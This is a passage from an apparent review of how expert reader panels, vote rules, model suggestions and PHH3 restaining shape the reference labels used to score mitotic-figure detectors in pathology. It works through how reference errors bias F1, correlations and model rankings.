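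Models that allow for shared errors can reduce this bias, but Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, note that the usual ones are difficult to implement. Dawid and Skene's simpler model may also add little for cell labels. When Klöckner and colleagues applied it to their players' labels, the results barely differed from the majority vote. All the groups confused fibroblasts with tumour cells, so giving more weight to the better readers could not have helped much.

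### Cells that nobody proposed

None of these methods can recover a cell that no reader marked. When readers search separately, a vote also treats an overlooked cell as a rejected one. *NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2021), which collected labels for all kinds of nuclei in breast cancer, explicitly assumed that a reader who had not marked a nucleus that others had marked did so deliberately. Yet its readers disagreed more about where the nuclei were than about their types. Of the lymphocytes, which are dark and tend to cluster, 53 per cent were found by at least 16 of the non-pathologists, compared with only 21 per cent of the paler fibroblasts.

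Two readers searching the same slide can still miss many of the faint figures. If each reader independently overlooks 20 per cent of clear figures, both will overlook only 4 per cent. If each independently overlooks 60 per cent of faint figures, both will overlook 36 per cent, and those figures would not be considered in any later discussion.

*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure designed to reduce this problem for MIDOG 2021, a competition to find models that detect mitotic figures on images from different scanners. The competition covered 300 breast cancers, with a region of 2 square millimetres from each. One expert searched every region and marked the mitotic figures and about as many look-alikes. The researchers trained a detector on these marks and set its confidence threshold very low, so it would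 propose almost anything resembling a mitotic figure. The first expert sorted the new proposals, most of which were not mitotic figures. A second expert then classified every cell without seeing the first expert's labels, and a third, also without seeing the labels, decided the cells on which the two disagreed.

The look-alikes are important because a second expert who received only cells that the first considered mitotic would have known the first expert's opinion. The detector is the weak point because it learned from the first expert's marks and so is most likely to miss the kinds of figure that this expert also misses. The low threshold should reduce that risk but cannot remove it. The final label is still a majority vote of three, so the procedure finds more hard figures without making the panel more likely to accept them.

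Aubreville and colleagues compared the resulting counts with those in the patients' original pathology reports. The two sets of counts did not differ significantly on average, and the ICC was 0.684, moderate on Koo and Li's scale. This is a weak check on the labels, because the pathologist who wrote the report may have used another slide from the same tumour and probably counted in another area.

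### Changing the panel

Wilm and colleagues tested how much a larger panel improves a model. They trained the same kind of detector on majority labels from different numbers of their twelve readers, using 35 tumours for training and ten for testing. The test reference included the cells that at least seven of the twelve readers had marked.

| Readers in training panel | Median F1 | Lowest to highest F1 |
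|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.625–0.763 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.728–0.769 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.729–0.777 |
| 7 | 0.756 | 0.730–0.765 |
| 9 | 0.763 | 0.745–0.771 |
| 11 | 0.763 | 0.746–0.769 |

With one reader, the result depended heavily on who it was. Using three readers made bad results much less likely, and adding eight more helped little. Wilm and colleagues conclude that a few careful readers offer the best compromise between performance and effort. They also compared panels of the readers who agreed most with the majority with panels of those who agreed least. With three readers, the two kinds of panel gave almost the same median F1 (0.751 and 0.756), but with nine, the readers closest to the majority did slightly better.

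Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the training panels came from the same twelve people as the test reference. Eleven of the twelve readers will nearly always reach the same result as all twelve. The reference also tended to exclude hard figures. A figure that each reader accepts 40 per cent of the time gets at least seven of the twelve votes only 16 per cent of the time, so a model that correctly found it would usually be marked wrong. The study therefore estimates how many readers it takes to match this group, and is weaker evidence about how many it takes to label cells correctly.

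A stricter test is to have a different panel label the same images. Bertram, Veta and colleagues did this with the breast cancer images from TUPAC16, a 2016 competition. Originally, two pathologists searched the images separately and two more judged the disputed cells. For the new labels, one pathologist searched all the images twice, and a detector proposed further cells.

The original training set contained 1,552 mitotic figures and the new one 1,999, but only 1,239 were in both. The F1 between the two panels is therefore 2 × 1,239 / (1,552 + 1,999), or 0.70. In the Dutch study of three pathologists, the two who agreed most had an F1 of 0.67. The images and readers were different, but two panels evidently do not always agree much better than two individuals.

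The new panel classed 246 of the original figures as look-alikes and did not mark another 67 at all. It also accepted 760 cells that were not in the original set. Bertram, Veta and colleagues think the original readers overlooked many of these. Some of the 760 may instead be cells that one original reader proposed and the second pair rejected, as they did with 881 cells in the 23 cancers mentioned above. Repeated searching explains only a small part of the gap, since the first pathologist's second search raised the number of figures by 30 and the detector's proposals added about 100.

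A detector trained and tested on the original labels had an F1 of 0.549, and the same kind of detector trained and tested on the new labels had an F1 of 0.735. The confidence scores suggest that the new panel was more consistent. Even a detector trained on the original labels gave the figures found only in that set a median confidence of 0.326, so it had found little pattern in them. But readers on a consistent panel can still share errors, and there was no evidence independent of the readers to show which panel was right about the disputed cells.

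### Labelling with a model's help

A model can help readers by pointing to a cell or by suggesting a label for it, which is riskier. In the MIDOG procedure, the second and third experts saw candidate cells without any suggested label. The TUPAC16 relabelling came closer to suggesting labels, because the readers received the detector's candidates sorted by its confidence. They don't seem to have been swayed much by the order, since they accepted only about 100 of the 5,824 candidates, roughly 2 per cent.

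Amgad and colleagues tested how suggested labels affect readers. They had 32 non-pathologists, mostly medical students and graduates, and seven pathologists label nuclei in breast cancer images. In three sets, several people labelled the same fields. Readers saw no suggestions in one set, crude suggestions from simple image processing in another, and better ones from a neural network trained on the crude ones in the third. Accepting a suggestion was easier than correcting it, because accepting took one click and correcting meant drawing a box.

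Amgad and colleagues then compared each person's labels with and without the network's suggestions. Kappa was 0.87 for pathologists and 0.74 for non-pathologists, so the non-pathologists changed their answers more. The changes seemed to be improvements. Amgad and colleagues combined each group's labels with a method like Dawid and Skene's, then compared the non-pathologists' combined labels with the pathologists'. The area under the curve rose from 0.92 without suggestions to 0.95 with them.

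There are two reasons to be cautious about that gain. The set without suggestions came first, so the readers had more practice by the time they saw any. The pathologists also saw suggestions in the later sets, and two groups who follow the same suggestions will agree more whether or not the suggestions are right. The study also offers a cheaper way to improve non-pathologists' labels, which is to have several of them label each field. In a simulation, accuracy rose with up to about six labellers per field and then levelled off. That applies to common types of nucleus, but the non-pathologists were not reliable on mitotic figures.

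Baltay and colleagues studied how the choice of reference affects the apparent benefit of a model's help. They used X-rays and untrained readers, so the study is weak evidence of how pathologists would behave, but the same problem could arise with any kind of image. Fifty-one school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with a model's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. The model was deliberately imperfect. It matched a public database's labels on 35 of the images and had been trained on other labels from that database.

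Judged against the database labels, the students were right 60.4 per cent of the time without the model and 65.3 per cent with it, a significant improvement. The researchers then had the radiologist and two trainees grade the same 50 images, and this panel classed 23 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the model raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not significant in the main analysis. The improvement was also not significant when the researchers counted all 23 indeterminate images as healthy, or all as diseased.

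The students answered before they saw the model's answer, so the researchers could tell how it changed theirs. In 184 cases a student switched to the database's answer, and in 59 a student switched away from it. Of the 184, 116 were on the 23 images that the panel could not classify. On those images, the model mostly steered students towards the database's answer, and nobody knows whether that answer was right. The panel is not a clear improvement on the database, because its members agreed poorly at first.

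For cell counting, a reference made by readers who saw one model's suggested labels could therefore favour that model in a later test, along with any others trained on the same labels. Readers who record their own answer before seeing the suggestion can still follow it, but researchers then have an independent label to use instead.

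## How errors in the reference change a model's score

A perfect model would mark every mitotic figure and nothing else. If the panel's reference contains mistakes, even this model gets an imperfect score, because every disagreement with the panel counts as the model's error.

### The score of a perfect model

Suppose the test slides contain 170 mitotic figures. The reference marks 136 of them (80 per cent) and 24 look-alikes, so 15 per cent of its 160 marks are wrong. A perfect model marks all 170 figures. Scored against this reference, its precision is 136/170, or 0.80, its recall is 136/160, or 0.85, and its F1 is 2 × 136 / (170 + 160), or 0.82. It also seems to overcount by 6 per cent, because the reference has only 160 marks.

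In general, let r be the share of real figures that the reference includes, and p the share of reference marks that are real. A perfect model then gets:

measured precision = r

measured recall = p

measured F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

model's total / reference total = p / r

Figures that the panel missed lower the model's precision, and look-alikes that the panel accepted lower its recall. If the model itself makes no errors, its measured F1 equals the reference's F1 against the truth, because swapping the two sets of marks doesn't change F1.

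Nobody knows r and p for a real panel, but agreement between panels gives a rough idea. If two equally good panels make independent mistakes, the F1 between them is about r × p, and a perfect model's F1 against either is close to the square root of that. The two panels that labelled the TUPAC16 breast cancer images had an F1 of 0.70 with each other, which implies about 0.84 for a perfect model. The example above is realistic, since its r × p of 0.68 is close to 0.70. The panels probably shared some errors, which would have raised the F1 between them, so a perfect model would probably score below 0.84.

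The best recent detectors score about 0.80 on hotspots. If their reference is no more accurate than the TUPAC16 ones, that is close to what a perfect model would score, and a further gain of a few points could mean either that a model has improved or that it has learned the panel's labeling habits.

The perfect model's score also changes from tumour to tumour. Suppose the reference is the marks of the reader from the earlier example, who misses 20 per cent of real figures and accepts 10 per cent of look-alikes:

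| Real figures | Look-alikes | Reference marks | Marks shared with a perfect model | Perfect model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 34 | 32 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 70 | 15 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 60 | 10 | 4 | 0.53 |

A model that scores 0.8 on one tumour type and 0.6 on another may be equally good at both, because the effect of reference errors on a score depends on how common positive items are. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated this effect for yes-or-no classifications in general. In one case, the model correctly classified 80 per cent of positive items and 80 per cent of negative items, the reference correctly classified 90 per cent of each, and their errors were independent. When a tenth of the items were positive, the measured specificity (the share of negative items that the model got right) was 0.79,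 close to the true 0.80. But the same set-up gives a measured recall of 0.50 instead of 0.80, because half of the reference's positives are false.

### Models that repeat the panel's mistakes

Here are four models tested on the 170 figures and the 160 reference marks:

| Model | Marks | Real figures among them | Marks in the reference | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 170 | 170 | 136 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
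| Makes mistakes unrelated to the panel's | 165 | 153 | 122 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Repeats half of the panel's mistakes | 165 | 153 | 148 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Repeats all of the panel's mistakes | 160 | 136 | 160 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The model that repeats all of the panel's mistakes has the highest measured score but the lowest true score. The two middle models are equally accurate, but the measured score is 16 points higher for the one whose mistakes resemble the panel's.

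A model can learn to repeat mistakes only if something in the image predicts them. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the perfect classifier has the highest measured accuracy when label errors depend only on an item's true class and the correct label is the most common one in each class. If a panel missed a random fifth of all mitotic figures, no model could predict which ones, so a model would score best by marking them all. But readers' mistakes do follow patterns. In the Dutch study, for instance, readers agreed less often on smaller cells, and a neural network could easily learn to ignore small figures.

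Random mistakes can also do some harm, because real models have to trade missed figures against false marks. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), the classifier that does best on contaminated labels is generally not the one that does best on the true labels, unless researchers judge classifiers by the average of their miss rate and false-alarm rate.

A developer who sets a model's confidence threshold using a reference that misses some cells will make the model slightly too strict. Marking an extra batch of doubtful cells raises F1 only if the share of the batch that is in the reference exceeds half the current F1. Suppose a set of slides has 100 mitotic figures, and a model marks 80 cells, 72 of them correctly, for a true F1 of 0.80. Marking a further batch in which 44 per cent of the cells are mitotic figures would raise the true F1, since 0.44 is more than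 0.40. If the reference leaves out a random fifth of the figures, the model's measured F1 is 0.72 and only 35 per cent of the batch is in the reference, just under the 36 per cent needed. A developer choosing the threshold with the highest measured F1 would therefore leave the batch unmarked.

The more a model's mistakes overlap with the reference's, the more they can raise its score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80 per cent of infected patients, judged against a reference test that detects only half of them and never gives a false positive. If the two tests' errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the measured sensitivity is 96 per cent.

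In the most extreme case, Foody simulates a classifier that does no better than chance and scores it against a reference with 30 per cent of its labels wrong, with the two sets of errors overlapping as much as possible. When half the items are positive, the classifier's precision and recall both work out at 0.80. No real counting model is that bad, but the example shows that a high score against a poor reference is weak evidence when the model and the panel could have made mistakes on the same cells.

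### Totals

Readers' errors also limit how well a perfect count can correlate with a reader's count. Treat each reader's count as the tumour's true count plus an independent error. The correlation between the true counts and the reader's counts is then the square root of the reader's reliability, which the ICC estimates. For a model that is less than perfect, the psychologist Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives:

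measured correlation = correlation with the truth × √(reliability of the reference)

When 23 pathologists counted cells in canine tumours, each in areas of their own choosing, their ICC was 0.70. Even a perfect count would therefore correlate with one reader's count at √0.70, or 0.84. Averaging three readers' counts raises the reliability to 0.875, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the limit on the correlation to 0.94. With twelve readers the limit is 0.98.

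A published correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable its reference is. A model that correlates at 0.80 with a single reader probably correlates at about 0.96 with the true counts (0.80 / 0.84). If the 0.80 came from a comparison with the average of three readers, the estimate is only 0.86. In either case, the model could still overcount steadily, because a steady overcount doesn't change the correlation.

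As with the ICC, the "truth" in these formulas includes any mistakes that readers share. Suppose 60 per cent of the variance in readers' counts comes from the real number of figures, 10 per cent from errors that all readers share and 30 per cent from individual error. Researchers would measure a reliability of 0.70, because readers share the first two parts. A perfect count would correlate at 0.77 with one reader and 0.87 with the average of three. A model that reproduced both the real number and the shared errors would score higher than the perfect count, at 0.84 and 0.94. Adding readers would not close the gap. With unlimited readers, the perfect count would reach 0.93 and the model would reach 1.

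### Few readers and few slides

An error that readers share is a bias, and adding readers or slides does not reduce it. Having few readers also makes the model's score uncertain, because another panel of equally qualified people would have led to a different score. Adding readers reduces this uncertainty, but adding slides does not.

*Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014) reports that the two first readers disagreed about 68 per cent of cells in a set of 23 breast cancers. One marked 1,088 cells and the other 1,599. They used the criteria of their daily practice rather than a common definition of a mitotic figure, and much of the gap came from a few cases. A model that marked 1,344 cells, halfway between them, would overcount by 24 per cent if the lower count were the reference and undercount by 16 per cent if the higher count were.

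To see how the size of the panel matters, suppose that readers' personal strictness varies, so that their long-run totals have a standard deviation of 15 per cent around the average reader's. If the reference total is the average of k readers' totals, its error from strictness has a standard deviation of 15/√k per cent. For three readers this is about 9 per cent, and for twelve about 4 per cent. Each slide also adds some random error. If that has a standard deviation of 50 per cent per slide, the combined error for k readers and n slides is

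standard deviation = √(15²/k + 50²/n) per cent

| Readers | 25 slides | 100 slides | 400 slides | Unlimited slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 12 | 11% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

With three readers, going from 100 slides to 400 hardly reduces the uncertainty in a model's score. Adding nine readers for the first 100 slides reduces it more and may cost less, since it takes the same 900 extra readings but no new slides. Many papers calculate a confidence interval by resampling the slides, which leaves out most of the uncertainty when there are only three readers.

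The assumed 15 per cent is probably too low for mitotic figures on the routine stain. In the study by Wilm and colleagues, twelve pathologists marked between 1,324 and 4,412 figures in the same 50 images, with an average of 2,743. A range that wide among twelve people suggests a standard deviation of about 35 per cent. A three-reader panel would then be off by about 20 per cent and a twelve-reader panel by about 10. Training and written criteria might narrow the spread, as they seem to have done for Ki-67.

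If readers differed only in strictness, so that lenient readers marked every cell the strict ones did and more, a majority vote of three would reproduce the middle reader's marks. The middle count would vary by about 10 per cent here, compared with 9 per cent for the average of the three.

The choice of panel can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A counts 5 per cent fewer figures than the average reader and model B counts 8 per cent more. It would not be unusual for a panel to be 9 per cent stricter or more lenient than average. Against the stricter panel, A seems to overcount by 4 per cent and B by 19, so A looks better. Against the more lenient panel, A seems to undercount by 13 per cent and B by 1, so B looks better.

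### One model and a future reader

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, examined this uncertainty in real labels. Olayinka used data from NuCLS, whose readers had labelled nuclei first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them, and compared the yes-or-no decisions of one fixed model, HoVer-Net, with those of five readers on 1,144 selected cells from five slides. The suggestions came from a different algorithm, so they did not simply steer readers towards HoVer-Net's answers.

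Readers' average agreement with the model was 0.547 both with and without suggestions. But in 1,018 of the 5,188 reader-cell pairs with an answer in both conditions, or about one in five, the reader agreed with the model in only one condition. In 515 of these pairs the reader agreed only with suggestions and in 503 only without, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. The suggestions may not have caused all of the changes, because readers are inconsistent from one session to the next.

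Agreement between the model and the readers is poor. Readers marked a nucleus at 87 per cent of the places where the model's answer was yes and at 81 per cent of those where it was no, so the model's answer barely predicted the reader's. Two parties who answered yes at random, one 52 per cent of the time and the other 83 per cent, would agree about 51 per cent of the time.

Olayinka estimates the chance that the model's answer for one of these cells matches that of a new reader who resembles the five in expertise and way of working. The calculation estimates how much the five differ, simulates many new readers with that much variation, and averages the model's agreement with them. It never combines the readers' answers into a consensus or treats any reader's answer as correct. The cells, slides and model stay fixed, so the result applies to new readers of these five slides, not to new patients.

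| Analysis | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the observed answers | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Variation among readers and cells, ignoring the model's answers | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Same cells easy or hard for readers and model | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| The same analysis with one slide left out | 0.499–0.646 | 0.506–0.640 |
| Extra dependence between readers and model | 0.420–0.629 | 0.409–0.639 |

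The 95 per cent interval for the second row was only about 0.52 to 0.53, so an analyst who used only that model would have seemed very sure of the answer. Across all the analyses, the estimates ran from 0.41 to 0.65. These are the lowest and highest estimates, not the limits of a confidence interval. The lowest assumes that readers and model tend strongly to disagree once other factors are accounted for, which seems unlikely, and the highest leaves out one particular slide. Five slides are also too few, since dropping any one of them could move the estimate by up to 8 points.

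The difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero in nearly every analysis, so comparisons can be more stable than absolute scores. But in Olayinka's simulations, when the dependence between readers and model differed between the conditions, the estimated difference was wrong by more than 2 points and its 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value. Suggestions from the model under test could create this kind of dependence.

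### Attempts to correct the score

If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, and the model's mistakes are independent of the panel's, they can recover the true scores. Ignoring the rare look-alikes that both mark by chance:

true precision = measured precision / r

true recall = measured recall / p

The model with unrelated mistakes had a measured precision of 0.74 and a measured recall of 0.76. Dividing these by 0.80 and 0.85 gives 0.92 and 0.90, which match its true precision and recall apart from rounding. Medical statisticians have used such corrections for decades. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three older methods that require independent errors and known error rates for the reference. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives a set of formulas in full.

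The same correction gives a precision of 1.12 and a recall of 1.09 for the model that repeats half of the panel's mistakes. Neither score can exceed 1, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. When a model repeats fewer of the panel's mistakes, the corrected scores can be too high but still look plausible. If an equally accurate model shared 129 marks with the reference instead of 122, its corrected precision and recall would be 0.98 and 0.95, both 5 points too high. The correction also needs values of r and p from similar tumours, since p falls when look-alikes are common.

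Latent class models, such as Dawid and Skene's early one, estimate error rates together with the truth, so the rates don't need to be known beforehand. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested how well this works when errors are dependent. They simulated 500 patients with five tests for an infection. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same patients, and the fifth was a bacterial culture, whose errors were independent of the blood tests' errors.

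The 95 per cent intervals from a model that allowed for dependence between the blood tests' errors contained the culture's true specificity in 97 per cent of simulations, compared with 8 per cent for a model that assumed independence. The second model underestimated the specificity of the culture, the only test with independent errors. It tended to class infected patients as healthy when all four blood tests missed them, so their positive cultures counted as false positives.

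Like the four blood tests, readers who look at the same stained cells can make the same mistakes. If they all overlook a faint mitotic figure and a model finds it, a latent class analysis that assumes independence will probably count it as the model's mistake. The better the model is at finding figures that readers miss, the more the analysis will underrate it. Even so, Keddie and colleagues found that assuming independence was much better than treating the culture as perfect. Treating it as perfect made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low.

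Allowing for dependence between tests helps only if researchers know where it occurs. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed real data on 320 patients tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Their estimate of the culture's sensitivity was 60 per cent when they allowed for dependence among infected patients, 74 per cent when they allowed for it among uninfected patients, and 67 per cent when they allowed for it in both groups. Okkaoglu and colleagues instead allowed for dependence between every pair of tests and used an analysis that shrinks the unimportant dependences towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the dependence was confined to either the diseased or the healthy, but the calculations often failed to converge when the dependence was complex. Mitotic figures are probably a hard case, because readers miss some of the same real figures and wrongly mark some of the same look-alikes.

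### Disclosing how readers made the reference

Reporting guidelines cover much of what a test report should include about its readers. The CLAIM checklist by Tejani and colleagues requires the number of readers, their qualifications and their instructions, with any training materials as a supplement. Authors should also explain how they resolved disagreements and what errors or biases the reference might contain. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise using several readers from different hospitals and recording any remaining disagreement with its likely cause, such as a poor sample. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* provides a checklist specifically for labelled medical images and applies it to a pathology project.

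Whether readers saw the model's output is especially important, because if they did, their errors could depend on the model's. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum criteria for diagnostic studies of AI. Its checklist includes this point, along with how researchers handled indeterminate and missing results. In NuCLS, readers skipped whole fields, which left 9 per cent of answers missing with suggestions and under 2 per cent without them. Counting the skipped cells as "no nucleus" would have distorted the comparison.

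An author could follow these guidelines and still publish a single F1 with an interval that accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of slides. Olayinka recommends stating which readers the result is meant to apply to, separating sampling uncertainty from assumptions about the reference, and not calling agreement "accuracy" without an independent reference. Authors should also state whether anyone on the test panel labelled the training data, since this is one of the easiest ways for a model to learn the panel's mistakes.

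The most useful thing to publish is each reader's own marks, made before any discussion. Other researchers could then calculate the F1 between readers, estimate from it what a perfect model would score, and see how much the model's score changes when they leave out one reader. To judge the model's totals, they also need each reader's count for each tumour. A model count 8 per cent above the panel's is a larger difference than that between the three readers if their totals were within 5 per cent of one another, but a much smaller one if the most lenient reader counted twice as many figures as the strictest.

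## Reference standards that do not rest on readers: marker stains and patient outcome

Publishing each reader's marks shows where readers disagree, but not where they all make the same mistake. Finding shared mistakes requires evidence from outside the routine stain. Some researchers have used a second stain that chemically marks dividing cells. Others have checked whether a model's counts predict patient outcomes, without checking individual cells.

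### Restaining the same slide

A dividing cell attaches phosphate groups to histone H3, a protein that its DNA wraps around. An antibody against the phosphorylated protein, PHH3, turns these nuclei brown and makes them easy to spot. To label individual cells, researchers stain the same slice twice:

1. The laboratory stains the slice with haematoxylin and eosin and scans it.
2. A technician removes the coverslip with xylene and washes out the colour with acidified alcohol, watching until it has gone.
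3. The technician applies the PHH3 antibody and a brown dye, and scans the slice again.
4. Software, or a person matching landmarks by hand, aligns the two scans so that each cell is in the same place in both.
5. A pathologist switches between the images, or overlays them, and decides which cells are mitotic figures.

Restaining ruins some slides. Bertram and colleagues left out 10 of their 50 canine tumours because tissue came off the glass or the antibody stained the wrong structures.

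The brown colour does not exactly match what pathologists call a mitotic figure. Phosphorylation starts early in prophase, the first stage of division, before the chromosomes have visibly clumped. It has usually faded by telophase, the last stage, when the two new sets of chromosomes have moved apart and are easy to recognise. A pathologist therefore can't simply copy the brown nuclei, and studies use them differently. In the canine study, one pathologist marked every brown cell, however hard it was to recognise on the routine stain, and added clear late-stage figures that had not turned brown. In *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023), the expert instead left out brown cells that showed no sign of division on the routine stain. Both references still depend on one person's judgement, but that person had information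 from the marker stain that an ordinary panel lacks.

### Accuracy and agreement in the canine tumours

In the canine study, 23 pathologists counted in three rounds, with increasing help from a model. The PHH3-based reference, available for 40 tumours, shows whether their counts became more accurate as well as more consistent.

| | Own area | Fixed area | Fixed area with model's marks | Model alone |
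|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for the count | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | – |
| Precision | – | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Recall | – | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| F1 | – | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correct side of the 5-figure cut-off | 76% | 87% | 92% | 95% |

The paper's summary reports that F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and ICC from 0.70 to 0.92, but these gains start from different rounds. The ICC of 0.70 is from the round in which pathologists chose their own areas, while the F1 of 0.68 is from the round in which the model had already chosen the area for them. When the area stayed the same and only the marks were new, the ICC rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

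F1 and the ICC both rose by 0.11 in that comparison, but the match is a coincidence because they measure different things. With the marks, the pathologists missed 38 per cent fewer mitotic figures, but their false marks fell by only 4 per cent, and 14 of the 23 made more false marks than before. The model helped them notice figures they had overlooked much more than it helped them reject look-alikes. The ICC does not distinguish these effects, and it would also have risen if all 23 pathologists had copied the same false marks from the model.

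The pathologists could see the model's confidence in each cell, and 20 of the 21 who answered a survey said that this number had consciously influenced them, mostly when they were unsure. Without a separate reference, nobody could have known whether they were converging on the right answer or only on the model's.

In four tumours with a PHH3-based count below 5, accuracy fell as agreement rose. The pathologists put these tumours on the correct side of the cut-off 75 per cent of the time in areas they chose themselves and 50 per cent of the time in the model's area, with or without the marks. Some of the 75 per cent was probably luck, since a pathologist who counts in an area with fewer figures and misses a third of them will rarely overcount. Four tumours are too few to show how often this happens. But the overall accuracy of 92 per cent is weak evidence of accuracy on tumours near or below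 the cut-off, because 15 of the 40 had at least 50 figures, and almost any method would classify those correctly.

In 187 of 1,150 comparisons, a pathologist counted more mitotic figures in the area they chose than in the model's area. Bertram and colleagues used the PHH3 stain to check whether the pathologist had found a better hotspot in 151 of these cases. The model's area contained more figures in 146 of them, and the pathologist's area in only one. In those 146 cases, the pathologists had counted more carefully or more leniently the first time, and had not found a more active area.

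The model's F1 of 0.83 may slightly overstate its performance, because the pathologist who made the PHH3-based reference had also helped label the model's training data, and all the slides came from one laboratory.

### One competition with two references

Aubreville and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between an expert panel and a marker stain. Their MIDOG 2022 competition tested nine teams' models on 100 tumours of ten types, half from people and half from dogs and cats. The official reference was a vote of three experts on the routine stain, as in MIDOG 2021. After the competition, the organisers restained the slides and had one expert label 98 of the tumours with both stains in view.

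The PHH3-assisted labels contained 15.0 per cent more mitotic figures than the vote. The difference between the two sets was larger than that, because each included cells that the other left out. For every 100 figures in the vote, the PHH3-assisted set had 115, and about 82 were in both. Measured against the PHH3-assisted labels, the experts scored as follows:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
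| Expert 1 | 0.926 | 0.611 | 0.736 |
| Expert 2 | 0.659 | 0.747 | 0.700 |
| Vote of three | 0.818 | 0.711 | 0.761 |

Expert 1 was strict and expert 2 was lenient. The vote was a little better than either, but it still missed 29 per cent of the figures. Other researchers have suspected that panels tend to miss lymphocytes, and this result is consistent with that.

Experts would not have found many of the missing mitotic figures by searching more carefully. Aubreville and colleagues re-examined the cells that only the PHH3-assisted labels included. Of these, 1 per cent were clear mitotic figures that the experts had overlooked, and about 88 per cent had a borderline appearance. The largest groups were prophase cells that looked like dying cells (31 per cent) and out-of-focus cells (28 per cent). Cat lymphomas, whose cells are very small, made up 9 per cent of the tumours but contributed 21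 per cent of the figures found only in the PHH3-assisted labels.

Every model's recall fell when the organisers scored it against the PHH3-assisted labels. The models were trained on labels from the same kind of expert vote, so they had learned to miss mostly the same cells as the experts.

The ranking of the models by F1 hardly changed. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models trained on similar labels, because a fault they all share will not change their order. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on different labels. The best model in the competition had an F1 of 0.764 against the vote, which was the official reference. A model that reproduced the PHH3-assisted labels exactly would have scored about the same, 0.761, which is the vote's F1 against those labels.

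### Cells that readers cannot recognise

Ganz and colleagues argue that PHH3-assisted labels are a poor standard for models that are given only the routine stain. Their 13 readers marked 20 regions on the routine stain, then repeated the task with the PHH3 images available. In the second round, readers could flag cells they could identify only with PHH3, and the researchers excluded those cells. The remaining labels should therefore mark cells that the readers thought they could recognise on the routine stain.

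Readers agreed much more closely. The average F1 between one reader and the consensus of the others rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The estimated ICC for a single reader's count rose from 0.41 to 0.88. The number of cells that at least six readers marked more than doubled, from 252 to 549.

The researchers then showed the 308 newly accepted cells to three pathologists, who saw only the routine stain. By majority vote, they judged 172 of the cells (56 per cent) not recognisable as mitotic figures. The readers who had accepted the cells knew they were brown, and this seems to have made them see signs of division that they would not otherwise have noticed, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

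Ganz and colleagues also tested how training on such labels affects models. They trained detectors on part of the MIDOG 2022 test images, which had both kinds of label, and tested them on the 20 regions that the readers had marked. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect model. It averages precision over different levels of recall, so it does not depend on one confidence threshold.

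| Model | Trained and tested on routine labels | Trained on routine, tested on PHH3-assisted | Trained on PHH3-assisted, tested on routine | Trained and tested on PHH3-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, routine stain only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Large, routine stain only | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Both stains | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

PHH3 does not seem to simply produce cleaner labels, because models should score better on cleaner labels. Models that saw only the routine stain scored worse on PHH3-assisted test labels when they had trained on routine labels, and training on PHH3-assisted labels brought little or no improvement. The model that also saw the PHH3 image scored 0.81. Size alone does not explain this score, because the large routine-stain model had more parameters. Results on a held-out part of the MIDOG images showed a similar pattern.

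The routine-stain models scored best when the researchers removed the 172 unrecognisable cells from the test labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the hardest cells would probably raise any such model's score.

The claim that the routine image lacks the necessary information is plausible but not proven. The three pathologists who decided which cells were unrecognisable agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.20, so another three might have removed a different set. A cell that people can't recognise may still contain a faint pattern that a model could learn from enough examples, and the collection had only 84 regions. On the MIDOG images, the small model's score on PHH3-assisted labels rose from 0.64 to 0.68 when it trained on such labels, but the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. A much larger training set might show whether the gain is real.

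### What the cell was and what the image shows

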